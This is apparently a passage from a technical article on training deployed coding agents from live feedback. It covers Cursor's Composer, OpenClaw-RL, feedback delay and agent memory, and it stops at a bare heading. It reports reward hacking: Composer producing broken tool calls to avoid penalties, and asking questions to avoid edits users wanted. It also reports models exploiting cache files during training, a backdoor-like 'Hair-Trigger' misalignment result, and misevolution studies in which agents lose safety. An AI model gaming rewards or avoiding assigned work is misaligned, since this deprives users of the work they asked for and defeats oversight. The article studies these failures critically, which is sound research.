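Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximises the total:

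π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β)

If one answer earns one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the old model. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a badly designed reward can therefore override even strong habits of the old model.

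The penalty also does not depend on whether a change is good. Raising the probability of one wrong token from 1% to 99% gives a divergence of about 4.5, which subtracts only 0.045 points when β is 0.01. If that token lets the model avoid losing one point for failure, the change still raises its overall score. If a developer uses each release as the reference for the next, many small changes can add up to a large one.

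By 2026 many agent developers had dropped this penalty. Lambert names the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. While building TMax, an agent that works in a command-line terminal, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they removed it by setting β to zero. Recipes without the penalty instead limit how far the model in training moves from the version that generated its data, because that gap is the main cause of failed training over 20 or more turns. Cursor still used a KL penalty for Composer 2's simulated sessions but doesn't mention one in its account of the live system.

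### Composer's five-hour cycle

In Composer's live training, which Cursor described in March 2026, software in the editor records how users respond to the agent. Cursor's servers convert those records into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If no score has fallen significantly, Cursor releases it. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

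Cursor measured the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

These figures come from the company itself, which published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits survived before, for example, about 82% would survive afterwards. Across Cursor's many users, a difference of that size could easily be real and useful. But survival is an imperfect measure of quality, because it can rise when an agent attempts only easy edits.

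### Two ways Composer raised its reward without helping

An agent reads a file or runs a command by writing a tool call, which is structured text that the harness carries out. Cursor's training system originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

For example, suppose success scores +1, failure −1 and a broken call 0, and let p be the chance that a genuine attempt succeeds. The expected reward for a genuine attempt is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is below zero when p is less than one half, so breaking the call has a higher expected reward whenever failure is more likely than success. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt averages −0.4 and a broken call scores 0, but the broken call deprives the user of a 30% chance of working code.

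Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick, but the policy gradient can produce it without any planning by the model. On a hard task, most updates make genuine attempts less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so no update makes broken calls less likely again.

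Subtracting a baseline can make this worse, because the discarded example is in effect treated as average. If 80% of attempts across a batch succeed, the average reward is 0.6. A task with a 70% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.4, which is below that average, so training would discourage genuine attempts at it even though most would succeed.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, any genuine attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward. A smaller penalty would have only partly fixed the problem. At −0.5, a broken call would still have a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

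In its second reward hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions where it would otherwise have made risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so a response without any could not lose points for bad code. The share of its responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

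Penalising every question would have been a poor solution, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor also gives Tab zero reward for doing nothing, but does so deliberately, to keep it from making suggestions that programmers would probably reject. Composer's zero reward for doing nothing was accidental, and it let the agent avoid work that users wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any fault in how Cursor collects or scores data. They also think hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users notice when their work is unfinished, whereas in a simulation hacking just earns a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. With the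 broken calls, a user's displeasure could not correct the model because Cursor had discarded the example.

Simulated training needs to be watched just as closely. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered the deleted function's signature from an old cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents.

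### Learning from what follows an action

A reward scores an action but contains no correction. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to extract a score and a correction from whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. They built their system for OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. The agent's model runs on a server, which keeps answering requests while other programs score past actions and train new weights.

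A judge model reads each action together with what came next and produces up to two signals, one of which is an evaluative score. To set this score, the judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. For example, if a user asks the same question again, the judge will likely vote −1.

The directive signal is a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses the correction into a hint. The system then gives the hint to the same model and calculates how it changes the probability of each token in the original response. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these new ones, so that next time it should check the file without a reminder. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.

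OpenClaw-RL combines the two in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = w₁ · L_reward + w₂ · L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. Every scored turn supplies a reward, which is one number for the whole response. Hints are rarer but give separate guidance for each token.

A vague or mistaken hint can pull the model far from its normal behaviour and make training unstable. The system therefore generates several hints and picks the one whose most likely next tokens overlap most with the model's own. It also caps how much a hint can change any one token. In a test with the Qwen3-32B model, the model reached its target in an average of 12.5 sessions with selected hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 with rewards alone, so random selection removed the benefit of the hints.

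In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B simulated three users, each with a preference that the first message of a session did not reveal. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists and other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly phrases. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet a user's preference three times in a row. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and compared it with Mem0 and Cognee, which store text and don't change the model's weights.

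| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing a model | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly worked better than using either alone when users shared a model. With one model per user, the combination was no faster than stored notes, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions against 13.4 for Mem0. So this experiment gives little reason to accept the extra difficulty of training weights for one person's simple preferences, although trained weights do save space in the context.

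The preferences were also much easier to measure than those of most real users. An agent can reach 100 tokens by padding its comments and can write "well done!" about poor work. The results show that the system can learn a consistent preference from a few conversations, but not that it can distinguish a user's real aim from an easily measured sign of it.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on longer tasks, where a single reward at the end gives little guidance about each step. Adding the judge's step-by-step scores raised the final result from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve math problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a graphical interface. They evaluated the interface agent on its training tasks, so its small gain may not carry over to new ones.

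### Later production systems

Cursor used hints in a similar way to train Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. When the model calls a tool that does not exist, that one error among hundreds of actions barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a list of available tools at the point of the mistake and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model without the hint towards those new probabilities, for that turn only. The hints come from Cursor's training process, so they do not depend on a live user correcting the model.

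In the talk *Scaling up Continual Learning* (AI Engineer, 2026), Ronak Malde, whose startup Trajectory helps companies train agents on their production data, said that training with this technique became unstable at about 120 billion parameters and 50 to 100 tool calls per task. The hinted model kept steering the unhinted one away from its chosen approach, and words such as "wait" and "but" became more common until the agent mostly hesitated. Malde's team reduced the problem by giving less weight to steps where the two versions differed strongly. He said that with this and other fixes, the technique beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a benchmark of long office tasks, but he gave no scores.

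Hints can also reveal too much. Suppose a user cannot log in, and the hint is that their login token has expired. Training on that hint may teach the model to assume, without investigating, that the token has expired the next time someone cannot log in. Trajectory has another model rewrite such hints, in this case as advice to search the logs.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a code-completion model on what users finally wrote. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tested it on programmers at its cloud business. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the gap. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever fills the gap as the right answer. Another model trims this answer to the length of a useful suggestion. In live use, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7%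 to 35.7%, and the improvement carried over to users outside the company.

Echo trains the model to reproduce a target instead of raising a score, so the model can't avoid a penalty by giving an empty or broken response. Its weakness is that it assumes users leave correct code behind. Training a model to copy examples can also damage its other abilities. Lambert recounts a navigation experiment in which researchers trained models on one set of direction words and tested them on another. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while copying examples cut it to 1.3%. Navigation is very different from code completion, but the result is a reason to test an updated model on more than its acceptance rate.

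Live environments rarely return a numerical reward, but a model can also be trained on ordinary text feedback. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that extracts knowledge from descriptions of errors and outcomes, trains it into the weights, and repeats the process with the improved model.

None of these systems learns immediately from each conversation. Malde calls his own company's current work "pseudo-continual" because it still trains on batches of past interactions and then uploads a new model. Cursor also uses customer data for larger, less frequent releases. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model built with SpaceXAI and trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, followed by reinforcement learning in constructed environments. The announcement mentions no live training cycle for Grok 4.5, and Cursor still offers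 Composer 2.5 alongside it.

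## How the speed of feedback affects what is learned

Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. Fast feedback lets an agent correct a mistake before repeating it many times. But the fastest signals are often weak evidence, and an agent that reacts strongly to each one can learn the wrong thing.

Drift, or how fast the right answer changes, also matters, along with the delays before feedback arrives and before the agent uses it. An agent may write a note as soon as it hears about a month-old bug, but the note may already be out of date because it describes the code as it was a month ago.

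### Early approval and later results

Suppose the agent that maintains the online shop adds support for discount codes. An engineer reads the edit and accepts it within a minute. Three weeks later, a customer combines two codes and the shop charges a negative amount. The engineer's approval showed only that the edit looked right to one person. Code that still works after a month has handled thousands of real orders, including combinations that nobody thought to test.

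*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) measured how much an early signal can overstate success. Users at first accepted 65.9% of the service's suggestions, but they then deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of those they had accepted. Excluding these lowers the acceptance rate to 49.1%.

Other faults take longer to appear. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, after projects had accepted them. Of 4,505 pull requests from coding agents, 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. Only half of these cases had appeared by the end of the first week, so an agent that judged its work then would miss the rest. Information available at the time of acceptance barely helped predict which changes would later need fixing, except for the number of commits,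 or saved steps, in a pull request. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

Slow signals also need interpreting. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from agents and people in *Will It Survive?*. Among lines that somebody later changed, the median time to the change was 40 days. But developers change good code to add features as well as faulty code to fix it. Only 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code appeared to be bug fixes. That figure is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from keywords in commit messages, a method that agreed poorly with human labels in their later work.

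The length of the wait can also change the conclusion. In the first two weeks, developers changed agents' lines and human lines at about the same rate, but after 90 days they changed agents' lines at about 65% of the human rate. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers analysed code from one agent, Devin, in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. One commit often changes many lines in the same project, and when the researchers allowed for this, only 3 analyses found the same result.

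Cursor also uses a slower signal, called "Keep Rate", to compare versions of its agent harness. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, defines it as the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become less frequent "but also crisper" as its tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

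### Why late feedback is hard to use

If the shop releases ten changes a day and an error appears within a day, about ten changes could have caused it. If the error takes 30 days to appear, about 300 could have. A programmer who can reproduce the error can test saved versions of the code, halving the range each time, and find the faulty change in about nine tests. A fall in repeat orders is harder to trace because no test can reproduce it, and it may come from several changes together or from a competitor's sale. An agent that has to explain the fall may attribute it to the wrong change and store a false lesson.

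Delay also makes recent work look better than it is, because failures take time to appear. An agent that counts a change as successful when no failure has been reported will overestimate how well its latest changes work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this error by leaving out pull requests they could not observe for the full 30 days. An agent that calculates success rates from its own records needs a similar rule.

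### The trade-off between noise and lag

Even when feedback arrives at once, an agent has to decide how much to change its mind. Suppose it estimates how many minutes the shop's tests take, so that it knows how long to wait for them. After each release it moves its old estimate, x, part of the way towards the latest measurement, y:

x_new = (1 − a) · x_old + a · y

Here a is the step size, between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the agent uses only the latest measurement, while with a small a it averages over many releases.

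Individual measurements vary around the true duration with variance s². Each update multiplies the estimate's old random error by 1 − a and adds a times the new measurement's error. In the long run, the estimate's variance v therefore satisfies v = (1 − a)²v + a²s², which gives v = a·s²/(2 − a), or about a·s²/2 when a is small.

The true duration also grows by d minutes per release as developers add tests. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap between the estimate and the truth, and the growth then adds d. The gap, L, stops changing when L = (1 − a)L + d, which gives L = d/a. Adding the squared gap to the variance gives the expected squared error:

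E(a) ≈ d²/a² + a·s²/2

A larger step reduces the first term, which comes from lag, but increases the second, which comes from noise. The error is lowest where the derivative, −2d²/a³ + s²/2, is zero:

a = (4d²/s²)^(1/3)

With d = 0.01 and s = 1, the best step size is about 0.074, so the agent should move only about 7% of the way towards each new measurement.

If each measurement arrives D releases late, the true duration grows by another D·d in that time, so the gap becomes d/a + D·d. The table compares three step sizes.

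| Step size | Error from noise | Error from lag, no delay | Total, no delay | Total, 50-release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 1.010 |
| 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.440 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.396 |

At the step size that was best without delay, a 50-release delay makes the squared error eight times as large. Choosing a new step size barely helps. The best one is now about 0.15, and the squared error is still about 0.40, because the measurements that have not yet arrived account for 0.5² = 0.25 of it whatever the step size.

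Delay adds the most error when the quantity being estimated keeps moving in one direction, as with the steady growth above, and the agent doesn't account for the trend. If the duration instead moved up or down by 0.01 minutes at random, the movements would partly cancel. The best step size would then be 0.01, and the delay would raise the squared error only from 0.010 to 0.015. An agent could also detect a steady trend and add it to its estimate.

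*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves a more general bound that gives the same two terms in this simple case. Over a wide range of drift, no other method can beat a well-chosen step size by more than a constant factor in the worst case, though the proof allows that factor to be large. The paper also shows that errors do more harm when they persist from one observation to the next. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors has the same effect on the bound as tripling the noise variance. Fifty complaints about one outage are therefore much weaker evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

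The trade-off also applies to training. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) finds noise and drift terms of the same form for a model trained in small steps, and no learning rate can make their sum arbitrarily small. The paper's mathematics is simpler than the training of a language model, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not which learning rate to use. Written notes have no step size, but an agent that rewrites a rule after every surprise behaves much as if a were 1. Waiting for several similar cases has the effect of a smaller step.

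### What delay costs in theory

Researchers in online learning, the study of programs that learn while they act, measure the reward lost to slow learning as regret. Regret is the reward that the best single option would have earned over the whole period, minus the reward the learner earned. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delayed feedback affects regret differently in stable and changing environments.

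If outcomes come from a fixed random process, delay adds only a limited amount to regret, because old results remain valid and the agent can store them and use them in any order. Suppose an agent chooses between two release procedures, one of which succeeds ten percentage points more often. A delay of up to 50 releases causes at most about five extra failures on average (50 × 0.1), however long the agent keeps working.

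If outcomes can change in any way at all, delay multiplies the bound on regret. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its own result before it acts again. With a constant delay of D rounds they need D + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only a small share of the rounds. If regret over n rounds is at most R(n) without delay, it is now at most:

(D + 1) · R(n/(D + 1))

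For R(n) = √n, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 50, the bound rises from 100 to about 714.

Joulani and colleagues' proof that this penalty is unavoidable covers only learners that see how every option would have turned out. An agent normally sees only the result of the option it chose, which researchers call a bandit problem. For bandit problems, *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of √((K + D)n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options. With ten options, a 50-round delay raises this from about 316 to 775, a factor of 2.4, so the earlier result was too pessimistic for such problems. Low regret is also a modest goal in a changing world, because even the best single option may become poor.

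When results arrive slowly, an agent can learn faster by using quick signals to predict them. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) tested this on data from GitHub and an online marketplace. The method learned faster when the quick signals predicted the final outcome, and did about as well as ordinary learning when they did not. Esposito and colleagues found that quick signals help if their relation to the final outcome is stable and there are fewer possible signals than rounds of delay, but not if that relation can change arbitrarily.

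Training on a fast signal can make it a worse predictor of slow results. Users' acceptance of code edits may at first predict that the code works, but a model trained on acceptance can learn to write edits that look convincing on a quick reading. A developer who trains on a fast signal therefore still has to collect slow results to check that the two continue to agree.

### The dispute over continuous updating

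Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that agents should keep learning after release if they still receive a reward and their world is too complex to master in advance. What works keeps changing because of the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and unfamiliar situations. They write that ignoring the reward "leaves performance on the table".

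One example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matched drivers with riders and kept learning from the results. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. But Lyft first ran extensive experiments that alternated between the old and new systems, so this is evidence for continual learning combined with validation.

Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A program that kept learning could hold the pendulum upright, while copies frozen at intervals of 30,000 steps got worse as the rust built up. Without rust, the frozen copies eventually did just as well. The experiment isolates the harm caused by drift, but its reward is exact and immediate, so it doesn't show how well continual learning works when rewards are noisy or delayed. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that an agent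 can trust, but they include acceptance rates among these, and the Lightspeed figures are a reason to doubt that acceptance rates are reliable.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, takes the opposite position. Its *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that changes be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". It warns that noisy feedback can make an agent worse, and that one bad automatic update affects every running copy. AWS offers no experiment in support, and it sells the evaluation service it recommends. In November 2026, Microsoft, which also sells tools for agents, promoted a similar system of testing before updates. Its post notes that an agent can lose accuracy even if its code hasn't changed, which is also a reason to update it.

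The stronger argument for testing every update is that an occasional update does serious harm. Suppose 19 updates in 20 raise an agent's success rate by one point, and the other lowers it by 30. The average effect is a loss of 0.55 points per update. With a test that blocks only the bad update, the average becomes a gain of 0.95 points. Noise alone is a weak argument for testing, because a smaller step size or a larger batch also reduces it. Larger batches would not have prevented Composer's broken tool calls, however, because the reward was faulty and more data would have reinforced them. A test that measured success in the same faulty way would also have missed them.

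Testing takes time, and the trade-off above shows roughly how much the delay matters. At ten releases a day, a five-hour test delays the estimate of the shop's test duration by about two releases and raises its squared error from 0.055 to 0.061. A five-day review adds a delay of 50 releases and raises the error to 0.44. In this example, a short test therefore adds little error, while the harm from a long review's delay could outweigh the review's benefit.

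Cursor's five-hour cycle largely satisfies both arguments, because Composer learns from live users and Cursor tests each version before release. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy, and accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning. They object mainly to people deciding when to retrain. The remaining dispute is whether a change may take effect before anyone has tested it, as happens when an agent writes a note and follows it in the next session.

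Frequent updates also shorten the time each safety test stays valid, because an evaluation covers a model only until its next update (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*). The 2026 conference paper *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a model can pass tests of its visible responses and still become misaligned after one harmless-looking update. The researchers built such models on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often this happens.

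*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that strict tests delay useful improvements, and recommends stricter tests for agents with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read. In the shop, an assistant that only answers questions about the code could start using a new note at once. A new rule for releasing payment code should wait for a test, because a few hours of delay does less harm than charging customers the wrong amount.

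## What inaccurate or incomplete feedback teaches

An agent can learn the wrong thing even from feedback that arrives quickly. The feedback may be wrong, as when the shop's tests passed on a release that stopped customers from paying. It may also be accurate but incomplete, covering only whether the task succeeded. For example, a release might work correctly but also copy card numbers into a log file that every employee can read. An agent that learns only from the tests would keep that release as a good example.

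### Agents repeat their stored examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how wrong verdicts affect three agents that store whole past attempts instead of written lessons. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. Another predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds. The third sorts traffic from internet-connected devices into 34 types, most of them attacks. Before each task, the harness puts the one to four most similar past tasks into the context.

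All three agents showed what the researchers call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. The harness may then store the new attempt too, leaving the agent with two bad examples to copy in later tasks.

The researchers compared four rules for what to store, starting each agent with 100 or 180 examples. The loose evaluator was a language model that judged attempts without seeing the right answer. The strict evaluator compared each attempt with the right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

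| What the harness added to the store | Patient records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network traffic, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts the loose evaluator accepted | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts the strict evaluator accepted | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt never helped. The loose evaluator nearly doubled the score on patient records, but it made the driving agent perform worse than it would have without learning. The differences on network traffic are mostly too small to matter, since a 0.4-point difference is about five of 1,200 cases.

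Two further tests with the driving agent are better evidence of copying than similar outputs, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. In the first test, the researchers replaced the paths in the retrieved examples with correct ones, and the agent did better. Its lead over the ordinary agent widened during the run when the harness stored every attempt or used the loose evaluator, but with the strict evaluator, the ordinary agent gradually caught up. In the second test, the researchers added random errors to the starting examples, and performance dropped within 500 tasks even though the harness stored nothing new.

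Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also improved on the driving task with the strict evaluator, but that test didn't include the loose evaluator or the rule of storing everything, so it doesn't show whether errors spread as easily in larger models.

Newer models still follow bad lessons. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested MiniMax-M2.1 on customer-service tasks for a shop, choosing cases where the agent's search returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. The agent made the matching error in 50% of 60 runs with the lesson in its context and in 30% without it, so the model often made the same mistake even without the lesson. The success rate was 40% with the lesson and 55% without it, a difference of nine runs that could be chance.

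Deleting a bad rule also may not remove the error, because a model can read the record of an attempt that the rule shaped and write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They had agents write guidance for each task from past attempts, then either kept the guidance or discarded it afterwards. Discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons. On simulated household chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when its guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was kept. The difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next was much smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%. Error reproduction would explain these results, but so would guidance that was correct for one task and too specific for the next.

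### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

The share of bad examples in a store depends on the agent as well as the judge. Let q be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, and b the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. The share of stored examples that are wrong is then:

w = b(1 − q) / (aq + b(1 − q))

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, and the agent stores every accepted attempt as an example. If 60 of 100 attempts are correct, the agent stores 54 good examples and 12 bad ones, so 18% of its examples are bad. If only 20 are correct, it stores 18 good examples and 24 bad ones, so 57% are bad, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A developer who tests a judge on routine work may therefore underestimate the share of bad examples on hard tasks, where the agent most needs good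 ones. To keep that share to 10% when only one attempt in five is correct, this judge could accept at most 2.5% of incorrect attempts.

The patient-records agent had roughly this problem. Its loose evaluator was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The store grew by about 1,780 examples, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of the new examples must have been wrong. The agent still scored well above the version with a fixed store. Perhaps an agent can learn which tables to search even from code that gives a wrong answer, though the study did not test this.

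Bad examples also lower q, which lets in more bad examples. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks when it retrieves a good example and on 10% when it retrieves a bad one:

q = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.1w

If the agent keeps working until nearly all its stored examples are its own, its success rate settles at the level given by these two equations. That level is 40% with a perfect judge, 25% with the judge above, and 14% with no judge. With the judge above, half the stored examples are wrong. On easier tasks, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time with a good example and 20% with a bad one, the success rate settles at 80% with a perfect judge, 74% with the same imperfect judge, and 50% with no judge. The imperfect judge therefore lowers the success rate by 15 points on the harder tasks and 6 on the easier ones.

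Deleting bad examples also requires judging results accurately. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting any example that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average, and they used the same evaluator to judge those results.

| Evaluator | Deletion of poor examples | Patient records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict | Yes | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
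| Loose | No | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Loose | Yes | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

With the strict evaluator, deletion helped all three agents. With the loose one, deletion lowered the network agent's score to 53.1, below the 60.3 it had with no new examples, probably because the evaluator let in bad examples and then removed good ones. A simpler rule deletes examples that the agent has hardly used recently, so it doesn't need an evaluator to choose what to delete. With the strict evaluator, this rule shrank the patient-records store from 1,012 examples to 302 without lowering the score.

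### Right answers reached the wrong way

A correct verdict can still support a false lesson if it covers only the answer and not how the agent found it. *Hippo* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports a case from GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The task was to list the projects a user had contributed to that had more than 100 stars, a mark of popularity. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold.

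The agent retrieved that lesson for three related tasks in which some projects did pass. It answered "N/A" every time and failed all eight attempts at each task. In a later version, the developers hid the answer from the model that wrote the lessons and left out successes that looked lucky. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. The developers made both changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

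Agents also learn from their records whether to check their work. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models experience that was out of date because the software had changed. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded on the new one 46% of the time. When the researchers instead wrote a history of the earlier task that ended by reading back the saved result, agents copied the check in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. When the written history ended with only "Done. The event is scheduled", agents checked in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%. So a record that contains only a successful result can teach an agent that checking is unnecessary. The experiment also shows a risk of testing agents with histories written by careful researchers, which may contain good habits that the agents' own histories lack.

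### What happens to safety when feedback ignores it

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent changes itself in ways that lead to unintended harm. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). In several of their tests, the agent improved itself using feedback about whether its work succeeded, and they then measured whether it still refused harmful requests.

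The workflow test shows the problem most clearly. A program called AFlow tried different workflows for 20 rounds to find one that solved more coding problems, but its score did not account for harmful code. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then chose among them. With Qwen2.5-72B as the model, the share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Although nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, the choosing step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed text.

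Changes to the model's weights had a slower effect. Models that trained on problems they had made up became less safe, even when those problems contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another agent, which operated a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites after learning from its recent failures.

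To test memory, the researchers had Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. Without these notes in its context, the model refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With the notes, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code. The researchers didn't compare the notes with unrelated text of the same length, so part of the effect may come from filling the context with material about coding, regardless of what the notes advise.

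Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, an action that had earned good ratings would be wrong for the next user. One medical agent, previously praised for reassuring people, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven leading models made such harmful choices 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without memory. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure measures how strongly a bad history can influence an agent, not how often an agent will build up such a history in normal work.

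A simulation of customer service suggests how a bad history might arise. An agent using Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests. It behaved stably until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. The rating accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction but left out the cost to the company. The researchers asked only ten test questions at each point, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

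The tool tests have a similar gap. An agent might write a program that successfully unpacks an archive of files, then reuse it on an archive from a stranger, which could contain a file designed to overwrite part of the operating system. The first success showed only that the program could handle an ordinary archive. In 25 pairs of tasks like this, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The tests didn't include a comparison with agents that wrote a new program each time, so they show that reusing tools can be unsafe, but not that it is less safe than writing new ones.

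Most of the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the main follow-up used models of about the same age. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, with memories that mixed accurate and misleading entries. When answering questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice 67% of the time with these memories and 27.3% without them. But on tasks involving tools, two Qwen models were about as unsafe without memory as with it, so memory does not explain their failures there.

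The follow-up also found no clear decline in safety over time from memory alone. Across all nine models, the average unsafe rate was 75.9% in the first round, 75.2% in the second and 80.1% in the third. The rate rose steadily only when simulated users rewarded risky answers. What an agent stores also matters. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that kept records of carrying out harmful requests became steadily easier to misuse. Keeping records of refusals made agents safer but less useful.

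### More memories, more violations

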